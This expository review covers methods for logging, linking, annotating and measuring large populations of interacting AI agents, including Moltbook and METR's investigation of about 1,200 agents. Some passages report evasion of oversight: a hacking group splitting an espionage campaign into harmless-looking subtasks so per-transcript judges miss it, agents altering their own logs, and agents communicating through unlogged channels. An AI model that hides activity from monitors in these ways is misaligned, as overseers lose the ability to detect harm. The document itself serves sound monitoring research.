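# Analysing large populations of interacting AI agents: automated annotation, its reliability and its cost

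## Why large agent populations are hard to analyse

Analysing a large agent population means turning the records of many interacting AI agents into findings about what those agents did. An agent is a language model that receives a task and then works in a loop, acting through a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reading the result and choosing its next action. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from chatbots by their autonomy. An agent works out for itself how to reach a goal, whereas a chatbot mostly answers a user turn by turn.

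Each run leaves a transcript. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a typical transcript contains the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and their outputs. Some developers also log the model's reasoning. The same activity can also be logged as a series of events, which are single timestamped entries such as one message sent or one file read. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) sort logging methods by where the software captures activity: across a whole run, at a single call to a model or tool, or in communication between agents. A log of isolated calls can record every call in full without showing who was communicating with whom.

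A population is a set of agents that can affect one another, either by sending messages or through something they share, such as a code repository or a market. Researchers turn its logs into data by annotating them, which means attaching a category, a score or a short description to a piece of a log. A codebook contains written definitions and examples of when each label applies. It can be applied by a person or by an LLM judge, which is a language model that reads the passage and returns the label. Researchers also have to choose the unit of analysis, the thing that gets one label. Dubois and colleagues distinguish questions about a message (does this reasoning contain a fallacy?), about a transcript (did the agent solve the task after first refusing?) and about many transcripts at once (do agents with longer reasoning succeed more often?). The transcripts in that last group may come from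 agents that never interacted. When agents do interact, the unit can also be a pair, a team or the whole population.

### Where large populations arise

Some large agent populations live in simulated societies whose rules researchers write. In *TerraLingua* (2026), the agents forage, reproduce, cooperate, attack one another and make artefacts, and a language model called the AI Anthropologist tags such behaviours in each agent's log. In *Human Values Matter* (2026), experimenters change the values of a simulated community's residents to count how often betrayal, deception or power-seeking follows. In these simulations, experimenters can examine the agents' daily actions, their resources and the conditions in the environment, and can rerun the simulation.

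Moltbook is an open network, a public forum laid out like Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. The dataset for *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) contains 3,251,763 posts and 17,746,686 comments from 28 January to 31 July 2026, or about 113,000 texts a day. The researchers had only the public activity, so they treated each account as one agent. Outsiders also cannot read the instructions behind an account.

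Companies and evaluators also run many agents in parallel. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents each got a virtual machine, access to a shared forum and the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They built tools for themselves and began to specialise. Other groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours trying to build a computer game. Such a population can also form by accident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Outside investigators had to piece together the agents' roles, norms and joint projects from some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

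What looks like one agent may be many. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a single attempt at a machine-learning research project in which the lead agent deployed sub-agents 79 times. The sub-agents generated 89% of the run's 13 million tokens (the words or parts of words that language models read and write), so a reviewer who read only the lead agent's side would have missed most of the text.

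### What pass rates and single transcripts leave out

Evaluators mostly report an average pass rate, the share of attempts in which an agent solved its task. The AI Security Institute lists what this number omits: why an agent failed, whether it did anything unsafe, whether better prompting or tools would have helped, and whether a bug in the test interfered. In its case study of 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models, one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy detector in 30%. A pass rate counts all of these attempts as failures.

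Reading the transcripts resolves much of this for agents that work alone, but less of it for a population, because many of the facts of interest are relations between transcripts. For example, an agent is a coordinator only if others take up the work it hands out, and the evidence for that is in the others' logs. In some of its game-building groups, Anthropic named one agent CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it, but the change of prompt made little difference to the result. Pilditch and colleagues caution that their own software classifies sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what the sub-agents then did.

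Shared habits are just as easy to miss. When 30 identical agents started together in an early version of the game experiment, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". The name is sensible, so nobody reading a single transcript would find it unusual. Shared habits also caused damage when agents had to manage jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. They set up programs that polled the queue 30 times a second, and one run ended with 2.4 million job requests, of which 117 were accepted.

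A group of agents can also settle on a choice its members would not make individually. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, summarises a study of this by Ariel Flint, Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Randomly paired agents each picked a word from a common pool and earned a reward when the words matched. They saw only their own recent rounds and were not told they belonged to a group. Agents built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B individually preferred "straight" to "gay", yet populations of six or more converged on "gay", while smaller populations showed no reversal. The setting is deliberately simple, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in real deployments, but it clearly shows that testing one agent or a handful can suggest the opposite of what a larger population will choose.

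Tracing how information spreads through a group is similarly hard. Anthropic split the facts relevant to a decision among four agents, so that the facts they shared pointed to the wrong option and the facts each held privately pointed to the right one. Groups of its Mythos 5 model chose correctly in about 85% of episodes and groups of the other models in 17 to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts came close to 100%. The groups failed when they didn't use a fact that one agent held. To find such a failure, an analyst has to know which agents had each fact, which passed it on, and which ignored it.

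Joint projects may be the most serious case. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites a hacking group known as GTG-1002, which had Anthropic's Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave these to other Claude agents. A judge that reads each sub-agent's transcript separately may correctly label every one harmless and miss the campaign. Anderson argues more generally that a group may have dangerous properties that none of its members has. Developers seldom test for this. In system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's capabilities and safety, he found only two sources of multi-agent evaluations: some basic tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business contest called Vending Bench Arena.

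Reading individual texts can also make a population look social when its agents hardly interact. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes two ways this can happen on a forum. Many agents may react to the same prominent post without engaging each other, or they may post a lot and get no replies. Each text might pass for conversation, and only the pattern of replies can show whether it is. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* compares Moltbook with Reddit and similarly finds that one-way, broadcast-like exchanges dominate Moltbook's comments.

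### The arithmetic of scale

People can follow a small population by hand. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich writes as a field observer of the AI Village, a project that began with four agents sharing a group chat, and charts the agents' daily runs. That method stops working fairly soon as transcripts get longer. When Transluce released Docent, its tool for reading transcripts, it said a single transcript could contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. The research run in *Transect* was far longer.

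Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluation produces 1,000 transcripts of 5 million tokens each:

- 1,000 × 5 million = 5 billion tokens
- at 0.75 words a token, 3.75 billion words
- at 250 words a minute, 15 million minutes, or 250,000 hours

Reading it all would take 125 people a year of full-time work, at 2,000 hours each. Each person would have read only a small part, so they would then have to compare what they found.

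As an agent population grows, the number of pairs that could interact grows faster than the amount of text. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a population of 1,200 has 719,400. Doubling the population roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Most pairs in a real population probably never communicate, but an analyst has to link the logs to find out which ones did.

Analysts with too much text to read usually sample it. Dubois and colleagues sensibly recommend drawing transcripts of different lengths, looking at runs that hit errors or limits, and reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. For independent runs, a random tenth gives a decent estimate of how common something is. Sampling works less well when agents interact. A random 120 of the 1,200 agents contain 7,140 pairs, about 1% of the total, so the analyst would be missing at least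 one side of the other 99%.

A language model reads faster than a person but can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *Human Values Matter* split each simulation log into three-day windows to fit this limit and had the model label each window separately. The model would therefore not see a promise made on day two together with its breach on day five.

### Three scarce resources

Human labels, computing power for reading logs, and computing power for running the populations are all scarce in this work. Using less of one usually means using more of another or accepting worse accuracy.

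Human labels are scarce because few people can provide them. A reviewer of a long run needs to know the subject and connect events hundreds of pages apart, and Pilditch and colleagues point out that reviewers' hours cannot keep up with the volume of transcripts and the pace of new models. Researchers therefore pay for model calls instead. In *Human Values Matter*, GPT-5 did the labelling, and people who checked 30 randomly chosen windows found no errors. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. If one window in twenty were wrong, a random sample of 30 would still contain no errors about a fifth of the time. *TerraLingua*'s AI Anthropologist audits its own tags in a second pass over each log. This uses more computing and saves human effort, but it may leave in place any mistake that the model makes both times.

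*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) has a language model write the codebook as well. The method takes many model calls per transcript, and the codebook can miss behaviour that the model fails to notice. The paper recommends treating the categories as hypotheses for human review, which brings back some of the labour the method was meant to save.

Automated labels can be quite inaccurate. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, labelled the same 56 steps from eight transcripts. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.43 for retrieval, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The person found planning in 11 steps and the model in 22, so replacing the person with the model would double the measured rate of planning. With only one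 human annotator and so few steps, some of the disagreement may be due to human error, but labels that agree this little are still a poor basis for counting behaviours.

Cheaper ways of reading agents' output can miss relevant cases. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", which costs almost nothing. The search found a few refusals but missed others because models refuse in varied language.

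The cost of running populations is easier to overlook. Agents that influence one another are not independent observations, so if 1,200 of them develop the same habit together, that is closer to one result than to 1,200. To learn whether it would happen again, a researcher needs replicates, meaning fresh runs of the whole population under the same conditions. Pilditch and colleagues note that a fixed budget may pay for fewer repetitions if a multi-agent evaluation uses more computing in total. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model with its groups of four, but for the game-building groups of up to 80, it reports averages over three versions of the prompt.

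The word-matching study by Flint and colleagues suggests that many small populations may not be a reliable substitute for a few large ones. The study varied the group from two agents to a million, and the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Running more replicates also means more logs to read and more labels to check. Outside researchers cannot replicate an open network such as Moltbook, whatever their budget, because they cannot restart it.

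In practice, the analysis is a series of steps that build on each other. Somebody has to record what the agents did, since unrecorded messages can't be recovered later, and then link the records by matching each message in one agent's log to the point where another agent read it. The analyst can then measure whatever takes no judgement, such as volume, timing and who writes to whom, before paying for a model or a person to label the text against a codebook. Codebooks cover only what their writers thought of, so the analyst also needs to look for patterns that nobody defined in advance. After that, the analyst can trace an outcome back to particular agents and messages, and check the results against human labels, the raw transcripts and, if the budget allows, another run.

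## Recording agents' actions and linking them across logs

The analyst first converts the raw record of the agents' actions into a table with one row per event. The analyst then uses the table to build an interaction graph, a network whose nodes are agents and whose links show who wrote to, read from or assigned work to whom. All later measurements start from the table or the graph.

### What a log can contain

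Wang and colleagues compare 16 studies of agent logging and sort the information each system keeps into five kinds. Which kinds are needed depends on the question being studied.

| Kind of information | What it contains | A question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution context | The acting agent, its state and its relation to other agents | Who started this sub-agent? |
| Inputs and results | Prompts and replies, tool arguments and outputs, messages | What had the agent read before it changed its plan? |
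| Runtime metadata | Times, delays, tokens used, cost | Which of two agents had the idea first? |
| Reasoning | Plans or explanations that the agent wrote down | Why did the agent accept the assignment? |
| Permissions | The agent's access rights and their source | Had anyone authorised the agent to delete the file? |

The systems commonly record context, inputs, results and metadata, which ordinary software operations already expose. Fewer record reasoning or permissions, because a developer has to make the agent expose its reasoning and has to attach permissions to each action. Watson, another tool in the survey, uses a language model to reconstruct an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. This reconstruction may be useful, but it is a second model's guess, so an analyst should store it separately from what the agent wrote.

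Communication matters most for a population, and at least five of the 16 studies capture it. ReDel, a system for agents that create further agents, records their messages and changing relationships. Mishra and colleagues keep an identifier with each task as one agent delegates it to another. Pathak and colleagues log both the sending and the receiving agent, and Seyedghorban and colleagues represent exchanges between agents as steps in a trace. ProMCP follows requests through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. It is among the five because the survey's definition of communication includes exchanges between software components, so perhaps only four record agents writing to one another. These are research systems, and the proportion that capture communication may differ among commercial products.

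Even with detailed logs from both agents, an analyst can't be sure that a message agent A sent at noon is the one agent B received a second later unless the two log entries share an identifier or the same distinctive text. Wang and colleagues find that logging systems do not consistently keep this connecting information.

### Inside the agent's software or at its boundary

A developer can put the recording code inside the agent's own software. AgentTrace, for example, wraps the functions that an agent runs and stores their inputs and outputs. Such code can read the agent's name, its current task and any reasoning that the software exposes, but it covers only the software it was written for.

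Agents' actions can also be recorded from outside their own software, by intercepting traffic at a boundary such as the operating system or a gateway between agents and their tools. AgentSight does this with small probes at the points where programs encrypt network traffic and call the operating system. It can record activity that the agent's own software never logs. But a network request recorded this way usually doesn't include the agent's name or purpose, so the analyst has to work those out afterwards. Most systems in the survey record from inside the agent's software, and only a few combine both methods.

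For large populations, it seems well worth combining agents' transcripts with records of the systems they share, because agents may communicate through something that nobody built as a channel. The 1,200 agents that METR investigated left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. METR needed both a copy of that store, which preserved the messages, and the agents' transcripts, which it used to work out which agents had written and read them. Outsiders studying Moltbook have less to work with because they can't see what an account read.

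### Why a tree of calls is not enough

Many developers record their agents' actions with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for following a request through a computer system. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation's name, start time, end time and, usually, the identifier of the parent span that started it. Spans that descend from the same first operation form a tree called a trace.

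OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for a single call to a model, which may return a reply or a request to use a tool. The database company Greptime (2026) notes that ordinary tracing had spans for web requests and database queries but none for invoking an agent. The newer conventions add separate operations for creating and invoking an agent, and they distinguish an agent on a remote service from one running in the same program. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises having the calling agent record the invocation and the called agent record its own work under its own name.

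When a lead agent delegates work to two sub-agents, each sub-agent's work is recorded under the call that started it, so a reader can trace any result back to the lead.

The tree of spans does not capture communication through a shared file. If one agent writes a note to a file and two others, started separately, read it, each read's parent is the reader's own run, and nothing in the trace links the reader to the writer. Making the write the parent would not help much, because a span has only one parent and a file may contain text from a dozen agents. OpenTelemetry lets a span carry extra links to spans elsewhere, but the software that reads the file would need the identifier of the span that wrote it, and an ordinary file does not contain one.

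### A minimal event table and its graph

A flat table of events avoids the problem, because any row can point to any earlier row. Seven fields are enough to start with:

- run: the run of the population to which the event belongs, so that replicates stay apart
- agent: an identifier that stays the same for as long as the agent exists
- time: when the event happened, with a note if the time is an estimate
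- action: one verb from a fixed list, such as write, read, send or assign
- object: the file, message or tool on which the agent acted
- content: the text that the agent wrote or read
- source event: the earlier event on which this one drew, where known

Each row also needs a number, so that other rows can be linked to it, and a pointer to the raw log entry, so that a person can check the row against the original. FOAP, one of the systems in the survey, keeps the raw events next to the tidied versions.

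Here is an invented example. A program starts agents A, B and C separately, in one run, to repair some code.

| Event | Agent | Time | Action | Object | Content | Source event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10:00 | write | notes.txt | "The parser fails on dates" | none |
| 2 | B | 10:04 | read | notes.txt | same text | 1 |
| 3 | C | 10:05 | read | notes.txt | same text | 1 |
| 4 | B | 10:09 | send | message 17 | "It fails only in leap years" | 2 |
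| 5 | C | 10:12 | read | message 17 | same text | 4 |

To get the graph, take each event whose source event belongs to a different agent, and draw a link from the source's agent to the agent in that row. The weight of a link is a simple count:

*w*(*i* → *j*) = number of events by agent *j* whose source event is by agent *i*, for *i* ≠ *j*

Event 2 adds a link from A to B, event 3 adds one from A to C, and event 5 adds one from B to C, each with a weight of 1. Event 4 adds no link because its source is B's own reading, but it preserves the path from A's note through B's message to C.

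A call tree of the same run would show the starting program with three agents below it, but none of these links. A list of direct messages would contain only B's message to C, so A would look isolated even though its note set off everything that followed.

Most of the work is filling in the source column. A message with its own identifier is easy to match. For a file, the usual rule would be to treat the latest write before the read as the source. If several agents have added to the file since the reader last opened it, the read has several sources, and the analyst should keep the links in a separate table rather than in one cell.

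METR had to reconstruct these links from transcripts. It had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, go through each transcript in stretches and pick out the most important messages the agent had written or read. METR then matched writes with reads, partly by extracting distinctive identifiers from the messages. A read counted only if the agent did something with the message. This restriction is sensible for a study of coordination, but it makes the graph sparser than one that includes everything an agent opened. The resulting table also had more messages than the agents had posted. METR thinks this was mainly because it included failed attempts to post. An event table should therefore use different verbs for trying to send a message and sending it.

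Links also differ in how much evidence supports them. In the survey, PROV-AGENT builds its graph from relations in the execution record, and Graph of Trace uses dependencies that the agents report. AgentGraph extracts relations from the text and includes a pointer to the span that supports each one. A link inferred by a model may reflect a real connection that no identifier records, but it may also be wrong. If the table has a column for how each link was obtained, the analyst can rerun any result without the inferred links and check whether it still holds.

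### What breaks the links

The first problem in linking agents' actions across logs is their names. The agents in METR's investigation chose their own, and one that called itself PHASEONE10841 had a successor whose name also began with PHASEONE. METR at first thought PHASEONE was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on its third visit to OpenAI that it referred to an agent. Confusion over names can distort the graph by merging two agents into what looks like a single busy coordinator, or by splitting a real coordinator that changes its name into what look like two minor participants. Investigators can avoid these errors by giving each agent an identifier it does not choose, such as the run number, and keeping a separate list of the names it used and when.

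The intended recipient of a message may also be unclear. METR's agents addressed one another in so many ways that METR had to use a strict rule to identify targeted messages, and it suspects that the rule missed a great many. A graph built only from the messages identified this way would omit any links the rule missed.

Analysts need to know when each action happened because an action can only influence later ones. METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the actions in between evenly. It tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, but times near the start or end of a transcript could be off by hours. An error of a few minutes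 is harmless in a chart of hourly activity, but it can easily reverse a claim about which agent made a discovery first or lead analysts to credit a file to the wrong agent.

Source events give a partial order even without a clock. In the example, event 1 must come before the other four, because they all depend on it directly or indirectly. Only the clock shows whether B or C read the note first.

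Truncated runs leave messages without a visible author. Some of METR's transcripts stopped early, and others lost a stretch when the agent's container, the sealed-off environment it worked in, reset. One agent found messages on the board that it had evidently written but did not remember sending. In another case, a program that an agent had left running posted a message hours after the agent's transcript ended. An analyst has to decide whether such a message counts as the agent's action, and should apply the same rule throughout.

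An unlogged channel is harder to notice than a missing entry because it leaves no gap in the table. METR found traces of several such channels by searching the transcripts for agents communicating outside the main board, including on external services. Even a known channel can be overlooked. AgentLeak, a study in Wang and colleagues' survey, finds that private information can leak in messages between agents without appearing in their final output, so a log of outputs alone would miss the leak.

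Combining logs from different software brings a less visible error when the logs describe agents' behaviour differently. Arthur's *OpenInference vs. OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) compares two rival schemes for describing this behaviour in spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* are still in development, and they specify that existing software should keep producing the older version by default. Two agents in one population may therefore follow different versions of the same standard. Converters help. Honeycomb describes how to rename fields that do not fit, using Anthropic's Claude Code as an example, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* imports transcripts from several logging tools.

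However, two logs can use the same name for different events. One program might log "read" when an agent chooses to open a file, and another when the software loads the file into the prompt automatically. Both entries would fit the same table, and the second agent would seem far more curious than the first. Wang and colleagues conclude that shared formats have so far standardised structure more than meaning. Using a language model to do the conversion does not remove the difficulty. FOAP does this while the agents run, and in tests its conversions succeeded less often as the events became more varied. Before comparing agents from different systems, an analyst can run the same short task on each system and check that the same behaviour produces the same rows.

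Logs that the agents can alter are weaker evidence than logs stored out of their reach. METR found some altered records in its transcripts and could not rule out others.

### Estimating how much is missing

With two separate records of the same activity, an analyst can use one to measure the gaps in the other. METR had the message board and the transcripts. Its check has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of messages from the board.
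2. For each message, search every transcript for the action that wrote it.
3. Divide the number found by the number sampled.
4. Look at each failure and work out why the search failed.

If the search finds who wrote 90 of 100 sampled messages, the transcripts contain roughly 90% of the activity on the board, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83 to 94%. The sample can be small because its precision depends on the number of messages drawn and hardly at all on the board's size.

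The fourth step matters because the failures have different causes. If no transcript belongs to the message's author, the dataset is missing a whole agent, whereas if the author's transcript stops before the message, only part of that agent's activity is missing. In its final check, METR found the action that wrote the message in 93 of 100 cases, and could attribute six of the other seven messages to an agent in its dataset.

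When a search fails to trace a message to its author, the transcript may be missing from the logs or the search may have overlooked it. In an early round, METR traced three of 15 messages about the attack it was investigating to their authors. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six, so METR's figure was low partly because its search missed transcripts that were there. An analyst can test for this by adding messages with known authors to the sample and counting how many the search traces correctly.

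The result also depends on what is sampled. METR's agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of board entries each, so a random sample of entries would have been mostly file fragments. METR therefore sampled only messages that were not files. Even then, an agent that posted 1,000 messages is a hundred times as likely to supply a given sampled message as one that posted ten. The check therefore estimates the share of messages covered, which may be high even if many agents that posted little are missing. Sampling from the list of names on the board would instead estimate the share of agents covered. Neither sample would include agents that read the board but never posted.

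An analyst can also run the check in reverse, by sampling messages that agents posted according to their transcripts and looking for them on the board. This would reveal deleted entries or an incomplete copy of the board. It cannot reveal a missing transcript, so analysts need both checks. Neither covers a channel that is absent from both records.

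## Measures that need no language-model judge

An analyst with an event table and an interaction graph can count words and links and measure the time between events. These measures are cheap enough to run on every message, and they show which agents repeat themselves, who answers whom and when activity surges. They also help the analyst decide which messages deserve a more expensive reading. Because they capture only the form of an exchange, an analyst who relies on them can miss agreement expressed in different words or mistake repetition for agreement.

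### Comparing texts

The simplest way to compare two messages is to count the words they share. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both messages, divided by the number that appear in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Analysts usually drop common words such as "the" first, leaving the content words. Suppose a post has 20 distinct content words, a comment has 10, and they share 2. Together they have 20 + 10 − 2 = 28, so the similarity is 2/28, or about 0.07.

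A comment much shorter than its post scores low even if all its words come from the post. If all ten of a comment's content words came from a post with 20, the similarity would be only 10/20 = 0.5, and with a post of 200 it would be 0.05. Agents on the same forum also share some vocabulary whatever they are answering. In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) correct for this shared vocabulary with a measure they call specificity, which is a comment's overlap with its own post minus its average overlap with ten random posts. A comment that would fit equally well under any post scores about zero.

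Word overlap misses the connection between "car" and "vehicle", but embeddings can capture it. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Analysts usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The embedding model processes each message only once, and later comparisons need only arithmetic on the stored embeddings.

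Averaging embeddings can give a false impression of agreement. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* averaged the embeddings of each day's Moltbook posts and found that the daily averages soon became almost identical, although the individual posts remained quite unlike one another. With tens of thousands of posts a day, the average can stay stable while the agents write about very different things.

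Novelty is the share of words in a new message that no earlier message in the thread contained. A file compressor can also measure novelty. Compressors shorten text by replacing repeated passages, so a new message that barely lengthens the compressed thread mostly repeats earlier messages. The same idea gives a distance between two texts, close to 0 if they are nearly identical and close to 1 if they have nothing in common. This distance works poorly on short messages, where the compressor's fixed overhead outweighs the differences between texts.

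### *Interaction Theater*

Shekkizhar and Earle applied these measures to Moltbook. They merged three public collections from 27 January to 17 February 2026, which gave them 800,730 posts and 3,530,443 comments by 22,651 agents.

The paper first tests whether individual agents vary what they write. For 5,000 agents with at least ten comments each, it averages the compression distance between random pairs of the agent's own comments. The average was 0.8 or more for 67.5% of agents and below 0.5 for 3.6%, so most agents did not seem to be posting from a template. This result deserves some caution because the paper rejects compression distance for comparing comments with posts, on the grounds that the median comment has only 22 tokens, and doesn't explain why the method should work better between two comments.

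Next they measured novelty in 20,000 threads. On average, 82% of the words in the second comment were new to the thread, compared with 32% in the fifteenth and about 10% in the thirtieth. Some decline is inevitable because any long discussion in one language reuses words, and the paper gives no curve for human threads to compare. Fewer than one post in twenty reaches 30 comments, so the figure for the thirtieth comment comes from unusually busy threads.

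The main finding on relevance is that 65% of a sample of about 50,000 comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with the post they appeared under. This presumably combines the 56% that had no content words in common with their post and others whose overlap was no greater than with random posts. Embeddings gave broadly similar results, with a correlation of 0.63 between word-based and embedding-based specificity. Only 5% of all comments were replies to other comments. Those replies overlapped more with the text they answered (0.095 on average) than comments made directly on a post did (0.024).

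To check the word-overlap and embedding measures, Shekkizhar and Earle had an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate 2,000 comments from 1 to 5 for how specifically they addressed the post. Comments with high word specificity averaged 3.29, and those with zero specificity averaged 1.38. Across the sample, the ratings correlated with word overlap at 0.556 and with embedding specificity at 0.587. Both measures therefore seem good enough to compare large groups of comments, but not to decide whether a particular comment is relevant.

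The judge also sorted the comments into categories, and the paper's abstract reports 28% spam and 22% off-topic. These percentages describe the sample, not Moltbook as a whole, because the authors deliberately selected 500 comments with high specificity, 1,000 with zero and 500 with negative specificity, and did not reweight them to match the platform. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the same category in 66.5% of 200 cases, with a kappa of 0.557. This is moderate agreement between two models, and the paper reports no human labels to compare them with.

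Shekkizhar and Earle conclude that designers can't expect agents to coordinate without a built-in mechanism for it. Moltbook is fairly weak evidence for that, because its agents have no common task. Agents repairing the same software would have more reason to read what the others write.

### Following agreement through a discussion

Text measures can also track how a group changes. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, simulated 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five language models worked out a short thematic label for an online comment. Each model proposed a label, revised it over one to five rounds while reading one-sentence summaries of the earlier turns, and then gave a final version. This produced about 125,000 utterances, which the researchers analysed with several process measures:

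- stability: how much of its previous label a model kept
- self-consistency: how similar a model's wording was from one round to the next
- confidence: words such as "clearly" minus words such as "might", divided by the length of the text
- influence: the embedding similarity between one model's output and another's output in the previous round
- intrinsic dimension: roughly, the number of independent ways in which the labels vary

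The labels generally became more alike, though not in every setting. With the first of five prompts, average word-sequence overlap rose from 0.62 after one round to 0.71 after five in groups of five, but fell from 0.77 to 0.69 in pairs. Intrinsic dimension fell from 7.66 to 0.42 in groups of five and hardly changed in pairs. A dimension below one probably means that many labels had become nearly identical, because the method estimates dimension from each label's distance to its two nearest neighbours.

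Two of the discussions show that models can converge without improving their labels. In one, the models began with distinct labels, including "Compassionate Condemnation" and "Misguided Compassion", and all ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". Parfenova and her colleagues judged that this lost some of the original nuance. In the other, the models settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which kept the meaning of their first attempts. Although the first discussion had the worse outcome, its overlap score rose more, by 0.61 compared with 0.45 in the second.

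The confidence and influence scores are less informative than their names suggest. DeepSeek's model seemed the most hesitant, perhaps because the researchers had left its reasoning in the text. If Gemma's label resembles the one Llama gave a round earlier, Gemma may have copied it, or both models may have used the same comment and summaries.

### Links, communities and threads

Researchers can analyse the interaction graph without reading any text. An agent's in-degree is the number of others that write to it, and its out-degree is the number it writes to. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* covers 5,981 agents and 70,145 links from the platform's first three and a half days. Every link has one sender and one receiver, so both degrees average 11.7. But the median agent received replies from six others and replied to only one, so a few very active agents produced most of the links.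 *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) also uses betweenness, which is high for agents that lie on many of the shortest paths between others. Such agents may connect groups that otherwise have little contact.

Reciprocity, the share of links that the other agent returned, was 19.7% in that early graph. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found 3.3% over 40 days and 6.7 million comments, and cites 22% to 60% for human platforms. Part of the drop may come from data collection, because Moltbook's API returns only some of the comments in deep threads, where two agents would answer each other.

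The same gap affects thread depth. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that no comment received a reply in 85.6% of threads with comments, but they had re-collected only 7,243 busy threads in full. Shekkizhar and Earle treat the 5% share of replies as a real feature of Moltbook because it appears in all three of their collections. If all three came through the same interface, they would have the same gap, and the true share could be higher.

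Analysts often find communities with the Louvain algorithm, which moves agents between groups to increase modularity. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if the links were rewired at random while every agent kept the same number of links (its degree). Comparing a network with rewired graphs is important because some impressive patterns follow from degrees alone. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* reports that over 97% of agents belonged to one connected network, with an average distance of 2.91 links between them. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds that rewired graphs are about as well connected as Moltbook but have much less pronounced communities. Degrees are therefore enough to explain Moltbook's connectedness, but its communities need some further explanation, such as shared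 topics.

### Timing and prediction

The burstiness index compares the average gap between an agent's actions, μ, with the standard deviation of the gaps, σ. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formula as

*B* = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

*B* is −1 for an agent that acts at perfectly regular intervals, about 0 for one that acts at random moments, and closer to 1 for one that alternates between bursts of activity and long silences. For gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 56 seconds, the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 22, so *B* is (22 − 12)/(22 + 12), or about 0.29.

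Zerhoudi and colleagues pooled 545,833 gaps between actions by Moltbook's 100 most active agents and found that 26% were under a second, far more than random timing would produce. Pooling weakens this test, because a mix of fast and slow agents produces an excess of short gaps even if each agent acts at random. The most active agent provides stronger evidence, with 58,995 actions and a median gap of 0.012 seconds. If it had spread those actions randomly over the 40 days, the median gap would have been about 40 seconds.

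*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the regularity of posting times to separate autonomous agents from accounts under human influence. Any figure for the whole of Moltbook may include both.

Agents can become more active at the same time without coordinating. Comments on Moltbook peaked at 2.2 million in a day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues trace this and other shifts to changes in the instruction files that the agents download. A shared timetable could have a similar effect, but Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, found at most weak evidence of the four-hour rhythm that people often attribute to Moltbook's agents. New posts also normally attract a rush of comments. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds that the rate of new comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, as on Twitter.

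Transfer entropy is a more ambitious use of timing. It measures how far agent Y's past improves a prediction of agent X's next action, beyond what X's own past already allows:

*TE*(Y → X) = *I*(Y's past ; X's next action | X's past)

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable gives about another. To test a result, the analyst shuffles Y's actions many times and checks how often the shuffled series predicts X as well as the original.

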